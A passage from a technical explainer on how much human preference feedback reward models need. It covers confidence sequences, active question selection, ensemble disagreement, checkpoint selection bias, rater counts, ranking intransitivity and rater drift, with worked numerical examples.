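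Intervals that are valid at all times, under any rule for choosing questions, are wider than ordinary ones. *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) says they are wider by a factor of roughly √(d log T) for d features and T observations, and cites proofs that widening of this order is unavoidable for some methods of collecting data when d is at least two. The paper proposes collecting the data with an algorithm designed to be stable, so that ordinary intervals are valid again in large samples.

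### A confidence set for the weights

Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, accept the extra width and give a formula without unknown constants. Take the total logistic loss over all labels so far and find the weights that make it smallest. The confidence set contains every weight vector whose loss exceeds this minimum by no more than

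radius = ln(1/α) + d ln(2eSL/d)

S is an upper limit on the length of the true weight vector, which the developer must know in advance. L is an upper limit on how fast the total loss can change as the weights change. For yes-or-no labels and feature differences of length at most 1, L can be (1 + S/2) times the number of labels. The formula applies once 2SL is at least d, which requires very few labels in small models.

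The proof again treats a likelihood ratio as a gambler's wealth. This ratio is the probability of the votes under some candidate weights divided by their probability under the true weights. The choice of question cancels out. By Ville's inequality, if the gambler spreads the starting money evenly over all weight vectors of length up to S, the total reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

As with a win rate, the analyst discards any candidate for the truth once the total wealth from betting against it reaches 1/α. To get a simple formula, Lee and colleagues bound the total wealth from below using only the money near the best fit. They shrink the whole region of weights towards the best fit by a factor c. The shrunken region holds a fraction c^d of the money, and no weights in it have a loss more than 2SLc above the minimum. This gives a radius of ln(1/α) + d ln(1/c) + 2SLc, which is smallest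 at c = d/(2SL).

The developer can stop collecting feedback once every pair of interest passes a test. For each pair, the developer finds the lowest loss among the weights that would tie the two responses or reverse their order. The pair passes if that loss exceeds the minimum by more than the radius, because every weight vector left in the set then orders the pair the same way. With probability at least 1 − α, the true weights are in every set in the sequence, so all the orderings are right when the developer stops. The developer may use past answers to choose new questions, and can add pairs of interest later without correcting for their number, because the same set covers them all.

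### Four kinds of response

For correctness and brevity, let α be 5% and S be 3. The radius after 400 labels is then 21.0. The weights that come closest to reversing the preference for short responses set θ₂ to zero. They predict that raters choose the short response 50% of the time, but raters chose it 60% of the time. This difference adds 0.020 to the loss for each of the 200 labels, or 4.0 in total. The weights that come closest to reversing the order of correctness and brevity are equal, so both predicted shares are 70%.

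| Ordering | Extra loss needed to overturn it, 400 labels | Extra loss needed to overturn it, 1,600 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over wrong, same length | 38.5 | 77.1 |
| Short over long, equally correct | 4.0 | 24.2 |
| Correct but long over wrong but short | 9.7 | 28.1 |
| **Radius** | **21.0** | **23.8** |

After 400 labels only the first ordering is settled, so the developer asks mainly about length. The last column assumes 400 labels on correctness and 1,200 on length, with the shares still at 80% and 60%. Every ordering now passes, so the developer can stop. Continuing to split the questions evenly would have taken about 2,450 labels.

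This confidence region requires many more labels than an ordinary one. An ordinary 95% region for two weights at a planned sample size has a radius of about 3.0, and would have settled all three orderings with about 300 evenly split labels. Part of the difference comes from the simplified formula. With only two weights, a computer can average the likelihood over the whole region instead of bounding it. That reduces the radius to about 8.6, so 640 labels are enough, with 200 on correctness and 440 on length. Lee and colleagues avoid this average because it is hard to compute with many features.

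The number of features is the main limit on the method. With 1,000 features, the same S and 100,000 labels, the radius is about 8,300. If the fitted model typically predicts 60–40 splits, its total loss is only about 2,000 lower than that of a model that scores all responses equally. Overfitting would widen the gap by several hundred. The equal-score model would still be in the set, so the method would not settle any pair.

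As with a win rate, the developer can confirm a suspected tie only by deciding beforehand how small a score difference is negligible, then checking that the difference is smaller than that under every remaining weight vector.

### Ordering every pair correctly

Choosing questions well can save many of these labels. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) seek a model that, with a stated probability, correctly orders every response pair in a fixed list. They assume that a linear model is true and no pairs are exactly tied.

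Many earlier methods for choosing comparisons try to shrink the uncertainty about the weights as a whole, or the widest interval for any pair. Zhao and Jun point out that width alone is the wrong measure for this goal. An interval for a score difference that runs from 1 to 5 is wide, but it leaves no doubt about which response is better. One that runs from −0.1 to 0.3 is narrow and still needs labels. Their ideal mix of questions therefore minimises the largest value, over all the pairs, of

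(zᵀ H⁻¹ z) / (θ·z)²

which is the squared standard error of a score difference relative to the squared difference itself.

In the example with two features, suppose each question can be about correctness or length, but not both. This criterion would put 24% of the questions on correctness and 76% on length, close to the mix of 400 and 1,200. A rule that minimised the widest interval would put 55% on correctness, partly because lopsided votes carry less information. Settling the three orderings with Lee and colleagues' formula would take about 2,750 labels.

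Dropping settled pairs saves more labels as the number of features grows. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d separate features, each with its own pair. The score difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on width alone needs about d/ε² labels because it spreads its questions almost evenly, while a rule that drops settled pairs needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200 labels.

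The ideal mix depends on the true weights, so Zhao and Jun's main algorithm approaches it in rounds. After a warm-up, each round estimates the weights, works out the best mix for the pairs that are still uncertain, collects a batch of labels, and removes the pairs whose estimated difference is clearly above or below zero. The number of labels grows with the lowest achievable value of the criterion above, multiplied by logarithmic factors, plus terms for the warm-up and for keeping the estimates stable. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method with the same guarantee. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term is within a factor of about 13 of this bound if no preference is more lopsided than 99 to 1.

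### Asking the same questions twice

The confidence bound behind this guarantee assumes a fixed design, in which no question depends on an earlier answer. An algorithm that uses earlier answers to choose its questions seems to violate this assumption. Zhao and Jun address this by fitting each round's model only to that round's labels, since each batch of questions is fixed before its first answer arrives. The final model needs a bound that covers all the pairs together, so the algorithm repeats every question from the main rounds and fits the final model only to the new answers.

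This uses fresh data as the remedy, which doubles the number of labels in the main rounds. The new answers must also be independent of the old ones. A rater who remembers the first answer would repeat it, so the developer would need different raters.

Even without the repeat, the proven version needs far too many labels for ordinary use. With two features, three pairs of interest, an error level of 5% and a clearest preference of 80–20, its formula gives more than 120,000 labels for the warm-up alone. The warm-up also requires knowing beforehand a limit on how lopsided the preferences are.

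Zhao and Jun's experiments used simplified versions of the algorithm that the correctness proof doesn't cover. One test used synthetic data with 15 features and 100 pairs, 40 of which were hard because their score differences were small. The warm-up took 75 labels, and the model was fitted to all the labels collected so far, with no second pass. Methods were scored by the share of pairs whose estimated difference exceeded its estimated uncertainty, which doesn't measure how often those orderings were correct. The simplified algorithm scored higher than five other methods at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling, which always selects the pair with the smallest estimated difference, scored lowest. It used its labels on the hard pairs, which all pointed in one direction, so those labels gave little information about the rest.

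A simpler greedy rule selects the pair whose interval extends furthest past zero on its shorter side. Zhao and Jun tested it on human preferences from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, using a frozen Gemma 2 model for the features and collecting labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, models fitted with this rule predicted held-out preferences better than those fitted with the same five alternatives. Zhao and Jun also had the fitted models pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and used two large reward models to judge the picks. The greedy rule did better on average than every alternative, but some of the confidence intervals included no improvement. These results support using the rule to choose questions, but they don't provide an error level for stopping, because each run ended at a set budget.

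### Normal intervals under online choice

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, keep intervals of roughly ordinary width and restrict how the data are collected. They assume that each AI model has its own weights and that its score on a prompt is the weighted sum of the prompt's features. Their method first mixes random pairs with pairs that include the model that looks best for the current prompt. After a planned number of steps, every pair consists of the model that looks best and a randomly drawn opponent. They prove that a corrected estimate of each model's weights is approximately normal, even though earlier answers influenced which pairs were compared.

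The result requires prompts varied enough that each AI model is the best choice on a reasonable share of them. Every model then keeps receiving comparisons, and the information about it grows predictably. In simulations with five and ten models, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true weights approached 95% as data accumulated. However, the theorem covers only a single point in time, with a large sample and many models, so it doesn't cover checking the intervals repeatedly as data arrive.

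Lu and colleagues also ranked five language models on 100 anatomy questions, with GPT-4 making the comparisons. In the final ranking, GPT-4o mini was ahead of each of the others on more than 95% of the questions. That result fits poorly with the requirement that every model be the best on a reasonable share of questions. The 95% is a share of questions calculated from the point estimates, and it does not measure confidence in the ranking.

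### When the next answer costs more than it is worth

A developer may not need a reward model to rank every pair of responses correctly, because picking the wrong one does little harm when the two are almost equally good. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture fine differences as well as find the best response, but they leave open how its accuracy affects the language model trained on it. Another approach is to give each question a price and stop when the answers are no longer worth the price.

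Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proposed such a rule for robots that learn a person's preferences by showing two possible movements. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the person's weights. The expected information from a question is

entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer if the weights were known

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a question with two options, it ranges from 0 when the answer is certain to 1 when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the person picks the left option 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Its prediction is then 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The person's own uncertainty accounts for 0.47 bits of this, so the expected information from the question is the remaining 0.53 bits. If the two possibilities are 60% and 40%, the expected information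 is only 0.03 bits. The robot subtracts a penalty for asking each question from its expected information, and stops when the result is negative for every question.

This rule can end collection long before an ordering is clear. In the example with two features, after n labels on length, the next one provides about 0.72/n bits about the weight for brevity, almost regardless of how the votes are split. If the price of a label equals the value of 0.01 bits, the developer stops after about 72 labels of each kind. If 60% of 72 votes favor the short response, even an ordinary 95% interval includes no preference. The developer also has to decide what a bit is worth, and the rule counts a bit about length as much as a bit about correctness.

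Bıyık and colleagues prove that stopping is optimal exactly when every question's cost exceeds the average information its answer would give. In that case, a longer list of questions can't be worth its cost either, because earlier answers can only reduce the average information from later ones. But the proof considers only lists fixed in advance, and choosing the second question after seeing the first answer can be worth more than following a fixed list.

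Suppose a person cares about either speed or safety, with equal probability, and is equally likely to want more of it or less of it. Asking which one matters provides 1 bit of information and costs the equivalent of 1.1 bits. Asking only about speed, or only about safety, provides 0.5 bits and costs 0.6, because a person who doesn't care about it answers at random. Each question costs 0.1 more than the information it provides, so we would stop under a rule that considers one question at a time. But asking which one matters and then asking about that one provides 2 bits and costs 1.7.

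In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, the rule stopped close to the best point in all four tasks, which included driving a car and reaching around obstacles with a robot arm. They judged stopping points by information minus cost, the same quantity that the rule is designed to maximise. They set the cost using 100 simulated users and tested the rule on 100 others. To set it, they looked for the point at which each simulated user's estimated weights stopped getting closer to the true ones, which a developer can't observe for real people. In their studies with human participants, 15 in simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot, questions chosen for information were easier to answer than those from an older method. Each participant answered a fixed number of questions, so those studies did not test the stopping rule.

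## When has a neural reward model had enough feedback?

Most reward models are neural networks, which learn their features from data. In a linear model, each response's correctness and brevity values stay fixed throughout the project, so every new label adds to the information from earlier labels about the two weights. A network computes thousands of values for each response, and retraining changes them. The matrix H, which measures how much information the labels provide about each weight, then describes features the model no longer uses.

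*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) chooses which pairs to label next using formulas that assume the features are known. It applies them to the last layer of a network that is retrained after every batch, a step it calls a heuristic. The method chose comparisons well in tests on two datasets with three language models, although existing reward models supplied the labels. It doesn't give an error level for deciding when to stop.

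Proofs exist for whole networks, but their conditions are far from practice. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a linear and a neural version of the same method. The neural version describes each response by how strongly each network weight affects its score before training, and keeps that description fixed. This is accurate only for a network so wide that training hardly changes its features. In *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), the required width grows with the 14th power of the number of comparisons, so 1,000 comparisons would require 10⁴² units per layer, before counting other factors.

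Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, let the features change. They bound how much worse the network's favourite response is, on average, than the truly best one. The true reward has to be smooth, training has to find the exact best fit, and the number of comparisons N has to be fixed in advance. The main part of the bound shrinks in proportion to

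N^(−β / [(d + 2β)(3 − 2α)])

Here d is the number of inputs, β measures how smooth the reward is, and α (not the error level) runs from 0 to 1 as raters' preferences for the best response become clearer. With ten inputs and β = 1, halving the bound takes about 4,100 times as many comparisons if preferences are as clear as possible, and about 69 billion times as many if nothing is known about their clarity. Language models have thousands of inputs. Real networks may learn much faster than the bound implies, but the bound doesn't help in deciding when to stop.

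### How teams decide

In practice, the contract often determines when collection stops. In the six-week contracts that Lambert describes, the first batches serve partly to improve the instructions, and teams expect to throw out more of that data than of later batches. They hope to see the model improve by week four or five. If it doesn't, the remaining batches may still arrive, generated with models the team no longer trusts. Lambert thinks teams have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used in a final model.

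Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) is one of the more detailed public accounts of collecting comparisons for a reward model. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches and held out 1,000 from each batch as test data. It retrained its reward models as the data grew and plotted their accuracy on the held-out comparisons. Accuracy rose with more data and with larger models, and according to the report it had "not yet plateaued". The report gives no rule for when to stop collecting comparisons.

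The report does explain why Meta stopped collecting example answers written by people. Meta stopped at 27,540 because it had found that tens of thousands were enough for good results. When staff checked 180 examples, the model's own answers were often as good as the human ones, so Meta moved more of the annotation effort to comparisons.

### What a learning curve measures

Held-out accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the rater's preferred response higher. Meta's final helpfulness model reached 63.2% on the company's own helpfulness data. With 1,000 test comparisons, a 95% interval around that figure is ±3 percentage points, so one week's improvement can easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

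A reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' votes can be low because the raters disagree, rather than because the model needs more data. If 60% of raters prefer one response and 40% the other, no model can match more than 60% of individual votes on that pair. Meta's helpfulness model matched 80.7% of votes when the rater called the preferred response significantly better, but only 54.7% when the rater called it negligibly better or was unsure.

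The mix of pairs therefore affects the curve. If half of the test pairs are "significantly better" and half are "slightly better", where the same model scored 60.9%, its overall accuracy is about 71%. If a newer assistant produces responses that are more alike, and only a quarter of the pairs are "significantly better", accuracy falls to about 66% with no change in the reward model. Testing every version on the same old pairs avoids this problem, but those pairs contain the old assistant's responses. Curated test sets can overstate accuracy because, as Lee found, they tend to produce larger preference margins than ordinary prompts do.

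Waiting for the curve to level off may also mean waiting forever. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A much larger reward model stood in for the raters and also judged the results. Each trained model picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt, and the researchers recorded the largest average improvement over an ordinary response. For M comparisons, this improvement closely followed

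a + b√(ln M)

where a and b are fitted constants. This curve keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about a tenth of the whole gain between 600 and 300,000. Going on to 3 million would add about 30% of that gain. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest models about equally well and would put the last figure at 37%. Under either formula, a team could truthfully report at any size that its curve had not levelled off, so it has to ask whether the next batch is worth its price.

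The experiment by Aouad and colleagues can't fully show how many human labels a neural reward model needs. It always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the additional prompts rather than the additional labels.

Whether more data appear to help can depend on the test. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the forum Stack Exchange, using readers' votes as preferences. With more data, the models steadily improved at spotting deliberately flawed answers. On questions with a correct answer, mainly the larger models improved. Tests of subjective preference showed no trend, perhaps because some of them reward a style, such as longer answers, and the models had become more neutral about style.

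In the 72-billion-parameter model, the training loss fell suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, a drop that could not have been predicted by extending the earlier curve. The source of the data also mattered. After training on 800,000 pairs from a single forum, the same base model scored 84% on one benchmark with data from Stack Exchange, 77% with Reddit and 69% with Quora.

A team can also compare reward models of different sizes. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), which used the PRISM data, larger models generally did better, but performance converged across sizes as the training data grew. If a large model still outperforms a small one, the small one may benefit from more preference comparisons.

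### What disagreement can't detect

Some teams train an ensemble, which is several reward models that differ in their random starting point or in the order of the data. If the models give very different scores to the same response, the data apparently don't yet determine its score. Ensembles are popular because calculating the uncertainty in full takes too much computation. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that even a normal approximation needs a matrix whose number of entries is the square of the number of weights, which is 10¹⁸ for a billion weights. They instead track uncertainty in a much smaller set of directions. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, track it only in the last layer, which has about 512 weights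 in their language-model experiment. Both methods leave out uncertainty about the rest of the network.

Disagreement leaves something out too. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the error of each of J models into a part c that all of them share and a part u that is its own. If these parts are independent,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

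average squared disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Ten reward models can agree closely and all be wrong if they share an error, such as overrating long answers. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.3, and each model's own error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The models typically differ from their average by about 0.1, but that average is typically wrong by about 0.3.

The scores alone can't reveal the error that the models share. If each response's true value were slightly higher or lower, and every model's error on that response changed by the same amount in the opposite direction, the scores would stay the same. Detecting the shared error takes new human labels, as it does with a panel of AI judges.

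Reward models in an ensemble often share much of the same network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten scoring layers on one copy of a Gemma language model and trained only those layers, 20,480 weights in total. The layers still scored the same pairs of responses differently, but they all used the same features from the language model, so the differences in their scores couldn't reflect uncertainty about those features.

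*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured how disagreement between ensemble members changes with scale in ordinary language models, which predict the next word or character. Making the models ten times larger reduced disagreement by 24% to 37%, depending on the model family. In a family of small models, adding training data changed disagreement little after an initial phase. Members that shared more of their training also disagreed less. If reward models behave the same way, a team that waits for disagreement to fall could make it fall by switching to a larger model or sharing more of the training, without buying any labels.

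Using disagreement to choose comparisons also has a mixed record. Cercola and colleagues note that the original 2017 work on learning from human preferences did this and found that it worsened performance on some tasks. Afrin and Shihab report that a 2022 study of language reward models found it no better than choosing at random.

### The best of twenty checkpoints

Teams usually save several versions of the model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the highest held-out accuracy. That measured accuracy tends to be too high, which is another case of the winner's curse. Suppose twenty checkpoints are all 70% accurate and the team tests each on 1,000 comparisons. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so if the errors are independent, the highest of the twenty is on average 72.7%.

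Afrin and Shihab prove a general limit for such choices. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the best of K scores is too high by at most

σ√(2 ln K)

on average, whether or not the errors are independent. For twenty checkpoints this is 3.5 points. Checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes on the same test set, which reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, it is about 1.2 points. Trying different settings and random starting points adds candidates that are less alike.

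The bias matters most when a team uses the same figure to decide whether to buy more labels. Suppose it stops buying once any checkpoint scores 72%. With twenty independent checkpoints whose true accuracy is 70%, at least one will reach 72% more than 80% of the time. *Llama 2* reports that training for more than one pass over the data could lead to overfitting, which is a good reason to compare checkpoints, but the team then needs fresh comparisons to measure the accuracy of the one it picks.

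### Predict first, then train

A developer who is still buying labels can test the reward model on each new comparison before training on it. The current model predicts which response the rater will prefer, and the developer records whether it was right before adding the comparison to the training data. In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid called this kind of evaluation "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". It gives a fair measure of accuracy because the model can't have memorised the answer. The developer can even use a different checkpoint for each prediction, because choosing a checkpoint by its past results doesn't inflate its score on a label that hasn't arrived.

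These predictions can support a betting test. Suppose the developer wants a reward model that is right more than 65% of the time. The null hypothesis is that no version used so far has had an accuracy above 65%. A gambler who expects 70% multiplies their wealth by

0.70/0.65 ≈ 1.077 after a correct prediction

0.30/0.35 ≈ 0.857 after a wrong one

If the null hypothesis is true, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the usual threshold of 20 keeps the error level at 5% no matter how often the model changes. If accuracy stays at 70%, reaching that threshold takes about 530 comparisons on average.

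The comparisons in this test have to be a random sample of the prompts, responses and raters that the developer cares about. If an algorithm picks most of the training pairs, the developer can draw every tenth pair at random and bet only on those. The comparisons can arrive in weekly batches as long as the model predicts each whole batch before it trains on any of it.

The gambler's wealth reaching 20 shows that some version of the model was more than 65% accurate, but that version may no longer be the current one. Suppose a model gets 120 of its first 160 predictions right, which brings the wealth to 15.3. A bad batch of data then lowers the model's accuracy to 60%. If the next four predictions happen to be right, the wealth reaches 20.6 and the developer rejects the null hypothesis. The rejection is correct if an earlier version was above 65%, but the current model is below it.

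To settle the question, the developer freezes one checkpoint, starts a new gambler with a wealth of 1, and bets on fresh comparisons without further training, so that every prediction concerns the same model. The earlier test is still useful because it takes almost no extra work and suggests when to freeze. If the frozen model fails, the developer can add its test labels to the training data and try again later. Wealth thresholds of 40 for the first frozen model, 80 for the second, 160 for the third and so on keep the total risk of a false pass at 5%. At 70% accuracy, the test takes about 655 comparisons for the first frozen model and about 780 for the second.

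A model that passes might still improve with more data. To measure what the last batch contributed, the developer can train one model with it and one without it, then compare them on new pairs. Only the pairs they disagree on need labels. Suppose the model trained with the batch is one percentage point more accurate and the two disagree on 10% of pairs. The more accurate model is then right on 55% of the disagreements. Detecting this with 80% power takes the same 617 labels as detecting a 55% win rate, and finding that many disagreements takes about 6,200 unlabelled pairs. If the last batch added too little to justify its cost, the next batch of the same kind probably will too.

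### How many raters per comparison?

The developer also has to decide how many people should judge each pair. Suppose one response really is better, and each rater independently picks it 70% of the time. The majority of five raters is right 83.7% of the time. The developer could instead keep asking raters until one response leads by two votes. Starting from a tie, the next two votes agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If they agree, they are right with probability 0.49/0.58, or 84.5%. If they differ, the votes are tied again and the developer asks two more raters. This takes 2/0.58, or about 3.4, raters on average, so it gives slightly better labels with about 30% fewer votes. The rule is a simple case of Wald's test because it always stops at the same likelihood ratio, (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4.

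Crowdsourcing researchers studied this decision before language models made it common. In *Get Another Label?* (2008), Victor Sheng, Foster Provost and Panagiotis Ipeirotis found that repeated labelling can improve both the labels and the models trained on them, especially when the items to relabel are chosen well. In *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2016), Ittai Abraham and colleagues designed stopping rules that also consider each worker's record. These rules did better than simpler ones in a simulation based on a real workload.

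The rule of stopping at a lead of two makes agreement between raters look much better than it is:

| Chance that a rater is right | Average number of raters | Correct labels | Average share of raters who agree with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4 | 98.8% | 95% |
| 70% | 3.4 | 84.5% | 88% |
| 55% | 4.0 | 59.9% | 85% |
| 50% (guessing) | 4.0 | 50% | 85% |

Raters who guess appear to agree 85% of the time, because the developer keeps collecting ratings on each pair until they do. With five raters for every pair, guessers would appear to agree 69% of the time, and raters who are right 70% of the time would appear to agree 75% of the time. The developer can avoid the problem by measuring agreement only between the first two raters, who rate every pair. They agree 58% of the time if each is right 70% of the time, and 50% if they guess.

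The table also shows that the rule collects the most votes on pairs where they help least. A cap on the number of raters per pair limits this waste. The developer can send pairs that reach the cap to an expert or record them as ties.

For training, it is often better to collect one vote on each of many pairs than several votes on each of fewer pairs. Preferences may have no right answer, and if 70% of people prefer B, a label decided by voting until one option leads by two will favour B 84.5% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this exactly doubles the score difference, from 0.85 to 1.69. The label also gives about 28% less information per vote about the score difference than the individual votes would. A team that asks several people about the same pair should therefore train on all their votes, not just the winner.

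Extra raters are more useful for test data. Suppose a reward model picks the better response 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. Its measured accuracy is 62% against single votes from raters who are right 70% of the time. This rises to 71% with lead-by-two labels, which is still well below the true 80%.

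## What does a valid guarantee leave out?

When a gambler who bets on B reaches a wealth of 20, the developer can conclude that raters like those sampled prefer B on prompts like those sampled, with at most a 5% risk of a false positive. A developer who releases B, or trains an assistant on a reward model fitted to the votes, usually relies on further assumptions. These may include that one score per model describes the votes, or that raters' tastes will stay the same. Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't test these assumptions.

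### A ranking that depends on the pairings

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. No Bradley–Terry scores can produce this, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player always chooses rock, another paper, and the third scissors. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three players the same score if every pair meets equally often, but ranks them if one pair meets more often than the others.

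This happens because the fitted scores make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Suppose raters compare A with B 200 times and the other two pairs 100 times each. On average, A wins 170 of its 300 comparisons, C wins 100 of 200, and B wins 130 of 300. The fitted scores put A 28 points above C and C 28 points above B on Arena's scale, which predicts that A beats C and C beats B. But raters prefer C to A and B to C. B would come first if the developer showed B and C most often instead, and C would come first if the developer showed C and A most often. More votes in the same proportions would narrow the intervals, but the scores would still be misleading.

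Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with unlimited data, fitting the Bradley–Terry model amounts to minimising

Σ (share of votes on the pair) × D(true win rate, predicted win rate)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here the average logistic loss added by predicting the wrong probability. The shares are part of what the scores mean, so changing how often raters see each pair changes the target. In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues built two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, only one of which followed the Bradley–Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for that set and 6.6 for the other.

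Adaptive sampling makes each pair's share of the votes depend on chance. If a team stops showing each pair in the cycle above once a betting test has settled it, the three tests will take different numbers of votes by chance. Each test will probably give the right winner, but any of the three models could come first in a Bradley–Terry ranking fitted to all the votes.

Reweighting removes this dependence if the operator knows how likely each pair was to appear. Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by that probability, which gives the three models in the cycle equal scores again. They also use sandwich standard errors, which stay valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is false. But the resulting intervals are for the best-fitting scores, so they don't show that C beats A 70% of the time.

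The ranking also depends on which models are included. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of B, and every pair is compared equally often. A now has two opponents that it usually beats, so its average win rate rises to 56.7%. C now has two that it usually loses to, so its average falls to 43.3%. A ranks first and C last, although no pair's win rate has changed.

An operator can choose what the ranking should measure before choosing a formula. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines several scores directly from the win rates, including the Borda score, which is a model's average win rate against the others. The method predicts the votes with machine learning and then uses the actual votes to correct the predictions, much like the correction for an AI judge. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true scores in 85% to 97%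 of runs with the correction, and in at most 20% without it. The method needs every pair of models to have a reasonable chance of appearing. It also assumes that, for a given prompt, whether a vote is missing doesn't depend on what the vote would have been. The intervals are for a single analysis of a large sample, so they don't allow for repeated checks as votes accumulate.

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) proves that Borda and Bradley–Terry rankings can put the same two items in opposite orders, even when the win rates are close to ones that the Bradley–Terry model allows. An item can also win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. In an example from *AnyRank* (2026), one robot control program scores 1 on 70% of its runs and 0 on the rest, while another averages 0.85. If the second scores 0.85 every time, the first beats it 70% of the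 time, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks the first higher however much data there is.

Before publishing a ranking, an analyst can test whether the votes contain a common order. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, measure how much of the variation in the results is explained by giving each model a single score, and compare this with the share expected by chance. For eight LLaMA-based models on Chatbot Arena, single scores explained 79.8% of the variation, compared with 26.4% expected by chance. For a group of Pythia models, a standard test rejected the hypothesis that all the models had equal Bradley–Terry scores, but Luo and Liu's test found no significant common order. They caution that this doesn't show there is none. If the votes contain cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the operator can publish the pairwise win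 rates or use a model with extra terms for particular pairs. One such model, by Spearing and colleagues, predicted baseball results better than the Bradley–Terry model in all nine seasons they studied.

### When the raters change

The usual interpretation of a confidence sequence assumes that every vote has the same probability p of favouring B, whatever the earlier votes were. Let pᵢ be the probability that vote i is for B, given all the votes before it. If these probabilities change, the intervals of Howard and colleagues contain

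(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

at every sample size n, with the stated confidence. This running average equals p only if the pᵢ are all the same. Intervals built from bets whose stakes change from vote to vote may not even contain the running average.

Suppose B's win rate is 70% for the first 500 votes, which come from enthusiasts, and 45% after that. After 1,000 votes, the running average of the win rate is 57.5%. If B's observed share of the votes is also 57.5%, a well-tuned confidence sequence runs from about 53% to 62%. That range correctly describes the votes so far, but current users prefer A. The running average won't fall to 50% until 2,000 people have voted at the lower rate. A betting test has the same limitation, since a wealth of 20 shows only that B's win rate was above 50% at some point.

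A developer who cares about current users can start a new confidence sequence on recent votes, with its own share of the error level. When tastes drift, it is a mistake to keep only the win rates that fall in both the old and new intervals, because the early intervals may lie near 70% and the later ones near 50%, with no overlap.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured drift in 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. The share of voters who said that both answers were bad averaged 17.1% across all these votes, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Changes in the prompts, the interface or the mix of voters did not explain the rise. Among voters seen over at least a month, the rise within the same voter was 1.90 points a month.

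The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the total change. It had fallen by up to 9.4 points in 2023, when there were few votes and they covered a small set of early models. Comparisons therefore seem more stable than verdicts on whether an answer is good enough. A developer who plans to release B once fewer than 15% of users reject its answers could see the rejection rate rise even if B doesn't change.

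Fixed reference models can correct for changes in raters' harshness. To adjust a model's results, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in harshness from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Random assignment helps when a developer has several candidates. If raters judge B against A in June and C against A in July, a change in taste can look like a difference between B and C. Assigning each rater at random to one of the two comparisons throughout both months makes the drift affect both equally. But random assignment can't show what raters will prefer in August.

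### Many votes from few people

Raters also differ in lasting ways, so one person's earlier votes help to predict their later ones. If each rater gives m votes, and any two votes from the same rater have a correlation of r, the variance of B's overall share is

1 + (m − 1)r

times what it would be with independent votes. With 1,000 votes from ten people and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the votes contain about as much information as 168 independent ones. If 500 people gave two votes each, the factor would be only 1.05.

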